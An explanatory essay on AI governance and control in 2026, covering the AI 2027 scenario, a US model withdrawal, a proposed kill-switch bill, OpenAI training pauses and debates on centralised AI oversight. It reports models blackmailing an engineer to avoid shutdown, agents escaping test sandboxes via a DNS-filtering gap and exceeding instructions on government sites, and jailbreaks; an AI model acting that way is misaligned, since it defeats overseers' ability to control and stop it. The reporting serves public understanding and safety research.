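In July 2026 the group published its own plan, "AI 2040: Plan A". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, with several companies in several countries developing AI over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Kokotajlo discussed the plan on a podcast from Lawfare, which uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. Scenario scrutiny is more useful to officials than choosing between two endings because it exposes the steps at which a policy could fail.

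### A reader in the White House

The best-documented reader in government is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo and opened by wondering when Skynet would be fully operational (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Douthat's interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), followed six days later. Vance said he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI #117*, encouraged readers to write their own essays, since a vice president might read them. But Vance's answer did not tie any policy to the scenario.

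### Revised dates and early results

The writers have changed their forecasts several times. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In December they corrected an incorrectly generated curve on a graph, and AI Futures Project released an improved forecasting model. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the original timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

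AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028, about 35 months after *AI 2027* was published instead of the predicted 23. AI Futures Project also conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It had made that estimate before a METR study found that AI tools were slowing programmers down.

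That grade covers only 2025. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, so the scenario was right about where companies would use AI. Its prediction that one company would pull far ahead was wrong, because several are still close together. Nobody can grade its boldest forecasts yet, because they begin in March 2027.

### Critics on both sides

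The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the scenario is too hopeful. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the work but considers only the race ending realistic, and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree, since they call their alignment assumptions in that branch optimistic.

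In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects that the story gives one side superhuman powers and leaves everyone else with roughly today's defences. He argues that if AI can design a dozen plagues that spread unnoticed, it should also help people detect and stop them. This is a good objection, but by 2030 the people in the story depend for nearly everything on AI with the same hidden aims, so better defences would help only if they came from another source. Buterin's point is therefore strongest as a reason to spread capable AI among many independent groups before anyone needs it.

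### Three camps and the policies they consider

*AI 2027* is closest to the first of three camps that Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare. They chose one text to represent each:

- *The Problem*, by MIRI, expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments act together, and calls for a global "off switch".
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, treats technology and free markets as the answer to every material problem, and regulation as an obstacle.
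- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities to shape technology according to their needs and to refuse harmful systems.

Each story makes some policies look natural and others pointless. Someone who expects extinction may have little interest in a complaints procedure for people wrongly refused loans. Someone who believes growth solves everything won't want to pay for an off switch. Someone who expects AI to entrench the powerful may not trust a treaty that powerful governments wrote.

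Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They would rather governments record the harms AI causes, test rules on a small scale and revise them.

The researchers' evidence is thin. One text can't represent a camp, and people who write manifestos usually leave out the alternatives. "Deterministic" is also a strange word for texts that urge people to change the future, and DAIR openly rejects the idea that AI's course is fixed. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die early isn't claiming that the outcome is fixed. The researchers find similar assumptions in government policy, including President Biden's 2023 order, but acknowledge that they haven't shown how any of these stories reached policymakers. Their own remedy works best for harms that people can survive and learn from, an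 objection they discuss but don't resolve.

Their criticism does fit *AI 2027* in one respect. Because humanity's survival depends on a 6–4 vote in the story, readers can easily forget that there were other choices, even though the writers offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

### Whether stories about a race encourage racing

A warning can also help cause what it describes. Officials who read that China will race whatever happens may decide to race first. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they don't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but their story could still become one.

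A story could lead a government to race by making it think its rival is less likely to slow down. Suppose the government values the outcome at 4 if both sides slow down, 3 if it races while its rival slows down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). It should slow down only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A story that lowers its estimate of *p* from 70% to 60% would change its decision from slowing down to racing.

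But the story might also convince the government that a race ends with Consensus-1. A race between the two sides would then be worth 0 instead of 2, and slowing down would be the better choice at any *p* above zero. *AI 2027* could lead a reader to either choice, depending on whether the rivalry or the ending makes the stronger impression.

Vance's answer about China suggests that he remembered the scenario's rivalry, but one politician's reply is weak evidence. He may already have seen China as a rival in AI. In January 2025, before the scenario appeared, President Trump signed an order declaring that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev).

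### Whether AI models imitate stories about AI

The charge has a second form, in which the reader is an AI model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to continue a text as its likely author would. It learns this from enormous amounts of text, including novels, film summaries and research papers about AI that misbehaves. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like the AI systems described in that text. *AI 2027* offers this as the reason "tropes" from science fiction turn up in the behaviour of real AI.

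Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on small models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained four versions on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, including text about hostile fictional machines such as HAL. For the other two, they mixed ordinary text with invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. The documents ranged from research papers and news articles to science fiction and film plots.

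The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

| What the model read | Bad answers on topics the invented documents covered | Bad answers on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
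| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped on both sets of questions, so ordinary writing about AI seems to make a small model's answers worse. Good examples had a large effect, even on new topics. Extra bad examples had a modest effect that didn't carry over to new topics.

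Companies follow pretraining with further training in helpfulness and safety. After Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this, the model that had read bad examples gave fewer bad answers than the one that had read only ordinary text, reversing the earlier result. Bad examples did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them late in pretraining. The benefit of good examples also lasted. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one.

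These models are far smaller than frontier models, and choosing an answer is much easier than carrying out a plan. The researchers trained each version only once and left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use. Because they mixed fiction with other documents, the main experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from stories.

Anthropic has tested stories on its own models, which are much more capable. In 2025 it reported that leading models, placed in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) further trained Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AI behaving admirably. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about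 blackmail. In another, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes Anthropic's public explanation that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious, and think Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction and fell back on it because its safety training had covered conversations but not this kind of independent work. A related test supports their explanation. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a character.

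But the researchers didn't train a Claude without science fiction to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Good stories could improve its behaviour whatever had caused the problem. Other material also helped, and a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the misbehaviour.

The Next Web (2026) suggests that the model simply recognised a familiar plot and continued it. That may be right, but it would not reassure the engineer, because the model still blackmailed someone, even if it copied the blackmail from a story.

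Writers don't have to stop publishing warnings because of this. A developer can leave a document out of a model's training while people go on reading it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. In many of the good examples, an AI considers the harmful option, explains what is wrong with it and turns it down.

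## Who could stop a leading AI model in the United States in 2026

*AI 2027* describes a single committee that votes on whether to keep running a dangerous model. The United States had no such committee in 2026. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two frontier models from public access in June, and OpenAI suspended training of a frontier model in the summer and again in September. The people who made these decisions relied on different powers, and none of them could have stopped every leading model.

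### The June executive order

President Trump, who had revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyberattacks. In April Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to a handful of partners. For models like this, the order sets up a voluntary arrangement:

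1. Agencies design classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count.
3. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

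In the 1980s Congress moved responsibility for the security of civilian computers from the NSA to the National Bureau of Standards. The new order gives the NSA's director the final say over which models it covers, while the Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only advises.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves every power agencies hold under other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the whole approach rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

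The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### How Commerce withdrew two models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public. The ban applied even inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening and kept its other models running.

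According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. The fear was that a jailbroken model would find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models for this reason would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

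Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence that anyone could use to check the company's account. Anthropic later said it had dealt with the problem by adding safeguards. That could mean that the flaw was serious, or that both sides needed a way to end the dispute.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. It sends these letters fairly regularly, typically to restrict sales of chips or chip-making equipment to named Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but the letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners.

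It also depended on two new legal claims. Commerce treated an AI model itself as a technology subject to export control, and letting someone use the model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had concluded in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter also applied to users such as a shopkeeper in Canada.

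There was little internal checking either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that no review was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported. Members of Congress had already sent their own letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), questioning what they called a significant new use of the law.

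Commerce lifted the ban in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The order was meant to protect security, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden loss of access had weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

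In return, according to DW, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. The government therefore gained some influence over models that did not yet exist, without a new law or even a published rule.

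An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because Commerce lifted the controls so soon, a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Until one does, any company that runs a frontier model has to assume it could receive the same letter.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare analysis, works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank strongly critical of Trump. He makes the argument more fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the administration's steps together work like a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

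The best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI introduced the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. No law required OpenAI to wait those twelve days, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that clashed with the Commerce Department.

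*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites a White House official who says the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. It also cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

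Conner is mostly right about the effect. "Licensing" may be too kind a word, since under an ordinary licensing law applicants know what they have to do, how long they will wait and where they can appeal. OpenAI knew none of this in June. But two companies in one summer are a small sample, and a company with less to lose might have refused the request.

Conner's main worry is favouritism. The government could, hypothetically, let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats, and nobody outside would know. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Similarly, Anthropic said in a statement on the day of the withdrawal that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair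 and transparent process set out in law.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the same events as volatile. Companies can plan around a strict rule, but they could not tell from the June letter which model would be next.

### A bill to require an off switch

Two members of Congress have proposed a more regular procedure. Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, with a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. Under the bill, US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a model down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened, such as:

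- an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The model would stay off in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and inspectors would check that the company had complied.

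The jailbreak that led to the June withdrawal probably wouldn't have qualified, because nobody has shown that it harmed anyone or that the model was pursuing goals of its own. The bill would give the government a clearer power than the one Commerce used, but in fewer situations. The secretary would also have to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move essential work to a backup system, which Forster's underground society lacked.

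The bill covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would not apply to a hobbyist running a downloaded model at home.

### How fast OpenAI could stop its own training

The government dealt with models that companies had finished or were about to release. During training, the power to stop a model lies mainly with the company building it. OpenAI used this power twice in 2026, after its AI agents had broken out of their test environments.

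In July OpenAI disclosed that agents taking part in cybersecurity training and tests had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company's August statement, says the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

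OpenAI also introduced new rules for its staff. Fortune (2026) reported that automated monitors would raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run at once.

An incident on 20 September tested these rules. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's own account, describes an agent that was practising internet searches inside a closed environment. After failing to reach a search engine directly, the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but the training job ended only after about two and a half hours.

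Under the August rules, staff should have paused the job about half an hour after the alert unless they had cleared it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the Hugging Face attack, and reaching a chatbot is fairly harmless, but an agent with a more harmful goal would have had the same two and a half hours.

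OpenAI then paused all training of its most capable models. The company dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision on 25 September. That was a few hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. One agent found keys meant for software developers on a Department of Education site, and another copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI also published its account of the 20 September escape on 25 September, so the public learned of it five days after it happened.

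The company set its own terms for resuming, saying it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards. It described those safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the new rules, adds that a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet.

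The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours measure different things, because the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In September, about 18 minutes passed before a human reviewer looked at the alert. Even if the reviewer had given the order immediately and the new system had worked perfectly, the agent would have been outside for more than 18 minutes. The automatic stop may matter more because it doesn't require a human decision, but it works only for the kinds of escape that a monitor can recognise.

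People who raise concerns inside OpenAI don't necessarily have the power to act on them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a dangerous model needs, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders also run a business that loses ground to its rivals whenever it stops. To their credit, they stopped anyway at least twice in 2026, though agents had already reached systems outside the company by then.

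### Outside evaluators

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has paused or whether its monitors work. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more opportunity to check.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit whose measurements *AI 2027* used, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

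OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR's staff can only write a report. Anthropic invited them and could presumably end the arrangement. Their reports could still lead someone else, such as a board member or a senator, to act, if the important part isn't redacted.

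Access also makes an assessor less free to speak publicly. In September, Condon reported, Transluce told the public that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Transluce did not need anyone's permission to disclose this. As an embedded assessor, it will probably learn much more about OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI will have some control over when and how Transluce tells the public about confidential matters.

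### Why companies can't easily stop together

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a competitor. In 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown, which would avoid this problem if every leading company took part. But American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and an agreement to delay better products could look like a cartel.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the subscribers cite the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did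 not need to wait for a waiver.

The case may be weak, because rivals can say the same thing in public without having agreed on anything. But a lawsuit can discourage companies even if it fails. If calling for a slowdown leads to a lawsuit, a signed agreement to pause training would be riskier. OpenAI's pauses did not raise this problem because the company acted alone.

The government could organise a joint slowdown itself, but Trump ruled that out in September. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

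### Models that nobody can recall

All of these powers work best on a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but open-weight models can run elsewhere. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, as examples of companies using these models. They consider the practice a security risk and warn that removing the models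 later would take years.

The letter that stopped Fable in one evening would not stop Chinese models like Kimi K3 and Qwen, because export controls don't apply to models brought in from abroad. The voluntary framework doesn't help either, because it excludes open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for these Chinese models.

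The House chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and building better American open models. The first proposal relies on the government's power to choose its suppliers. It would remove the models from some important places but leave them running everywhere else. The second would give companies an alternative to Chinese suppliers, but nobody could recall an American open-weight model either.

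The federal government could also require an American developer to get a licence before publishing its model's weights. That might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include protections for speech either way.

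China may itself restrict some future models. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps, which Commerce treated as an export in June. It also exempts technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simpler licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Even under strict final rules, China could not recall a model that Airbnb has already downloaded.

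### Many switches in place of one

| Who | What they could stop | Speed | Legal basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and leaders | OpenAI's own training and models | About 2.5 hours in September; since November, 35 seconds from an order | Ownership and company policy | Other companies' models |
| Commerce Department | Foreign use of an American model, and in practice all use | The same evening | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on a disputed reading | Copies people have already downloaded |
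| White House | A planned release, by asking the company to wait | GPT-5.6 waited 12 days | None; companies comply voluntarily | Open-weight models |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, though their reports may persuade others | No fixed time | Agreements with the companies | Redactions and delays |
| Leading companies acting together | Most frontier training in the United States | Untested | None, and a risk of antitrust suits | Companies that don't join |
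| Chinese government | Future exports of listed technologies | Registration now, licences later | Draft export controls | Models that are already public |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Their own copy | At once | Control of their own computer | Every other copy |

In films about AI, the machine usually has a single off switch. Skynet's operators try to use it too late in *Terminator 2*, and Forbin seals the switch inside a mountain in *Colossus*. The legal writer Yona introduces the AI Kill Switch Act through the *Terminator* films, and an AI that fights a shutdown order could certainly have come from them. But most of the bill consists of deadlines, audits and appeals, the kind of procedure that Chris Noessel found missing from films about AI.

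Fiction's single switch is a poor guide to what happened in 2026. The June withdrawal of Fable started with a warning from another company, needed a cabinet secretary's signature, and took effect because Anthropic complied. Fable played no part in the decision. Named partners received a licence exemption, and Fable was back in less than three weeks. Involving more people doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, because each of them can stop only some models and most can also decide to restart them.

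Films are more accurate about decisions that nobody can undo. Forbin's mistake is to put Colossus out of reach before anyone knows how it will behave. A company that publishes a model's weights can't undo that decision either, though the model doesn't rule anyone and the company may have good reasons for sharing it.

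## Proposals for one controller of advanced AI and for many

In 2026 nobody in the United States and no international body could stop every leading AI model. Some researchers want to create a body that can. Others think such a body would be more dangerous than most of what it would prevent, and prefer to have many developers, regulators and users who can check one another. Much of the disagreement comes from treating control of AI as one power when it is several: building the most capable models, forbidding others to build them, deciding what the models do, and switching them off. A body could hold any one of these powers without the others.

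### A world with one decision-maker

The extreme case is the singleton. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) requires it to be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code might qualify, if enough people followed it and favoured others who did, until anyone who ignored it would be at a serious disadvantage.

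A singleton could take many forms, of which Colossus is one rather nasty example, and it need not run everything. People living under one could pursue quite different aims, as they do in a liberal democracy, and elect the representatives who set its policies. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise interfere so little that people hardly noticed it.

The argument for a singleton is that some problems cannot be solved without one. An authority above all the states in an arms race, for example, could make them stop together. Bostrom adds that a state or small group with a decisive lead in technology might use it to take most of the world's resources. That state or group could become a singleton, but a singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

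Bostrom thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually, because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into states and international organisations. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because empires have also broken up and there are far more independent states now than in 1945.

A singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever, whether it was a just world republic guarding against tyrants or a tyranny guarding against reformers.

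### What earlier international bodies suggest

No singleton has ever existed, but many central institutions have. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, climate and other treaties. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most trade rules, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

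A central body has more political power than separate ones. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures altogether for fear of conflict with the WTO. But a body that frightens negotiators in other fields can also do harm there. Separate agreements, meanwhile, can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree to amend it.

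Centralisation saves money and makes it easier for small countries and charities to take part, because they can't send people to every meeting about AI. Separate bodies also have to hire from the same small pool of machine-learning specialists.

But central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, but in the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. If talks on AI took that long, the frontier models at the start would be obsolete long before the end.

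Central bodies can also be brittle. Lobbyists can more easily get regulators to serve the industry they regulate if there is only one regulator to capture. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Rich companies can cope with many regulators too, since they can afford to send someone to every meeting. A central body that fails may discredit later attempts, and one that survives without achieving anything may block better ones.

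Strict rules also discourage countries from joining an agreement, while rules loose enough for every country to accept may achieve little. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. This weakened the agreement for every other country as well, and the United States later left it. The same problem is likely with AI because the countries that lead in it have the most to lose from strict rules.

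Forum shopping, in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever body suits it, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property in trade from one United Nations body to another and then to the WTO, although poorer countries objected. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when talks stalled, and won a ban. A single AI body would prevent both kinds of move.

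A single institution can coordinate policy by giving everybody the same rules, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate by themselves and learn from one another's experiments. The WTO itself grew out of an earlier agreement and many regional treaties, though this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether governance is centralised, and that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether the existing bodies conflicted, cooperated and filled gaps before replacing them. Six years later, Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes global AI governance as "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding".

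Waiting to see how the institutions turn out was sensible advice for problems that get worse slowly, but it is much less convincing for anything irreversible. People who expect superintelligence soon also don't think there is time to wait.

### A treaty to forbid superintelligence

A treaty could centralise the power to ban AI systems without creating a central developer. Miotti (2023) proposed, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, banning any AI system trained with more than an agreed amount of computing. The most detailed recent version comes from MIRI, the group that wants a global off switch. The *Summary* (2026) of its plan starts from the claim that superhuman AI built by present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it.

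Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set two limits on training, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
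- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, people can do as they like.

A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 79 years to reach the upper limit. A thousand such chips would reach the lower limit in about seven hours and the upper limit in about 29 days. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took roughly four times as many operations as the upper limit, so the treaty would have banned it.

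The plan depends on AI chips being expensive, specialised and made by very few companies. Governments would find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check whether data centres were running old models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. The treaty would also ban research that aims at superintelligence or would make cheating easier. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

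Scher and colleagues want a halt to be enforced globally because a partial one would gain little time. They estimated that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. They point out that people who consider extinction unlikely can still support a halt. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, and governments spend heavily to prevent nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than that and would kill far fewer people.

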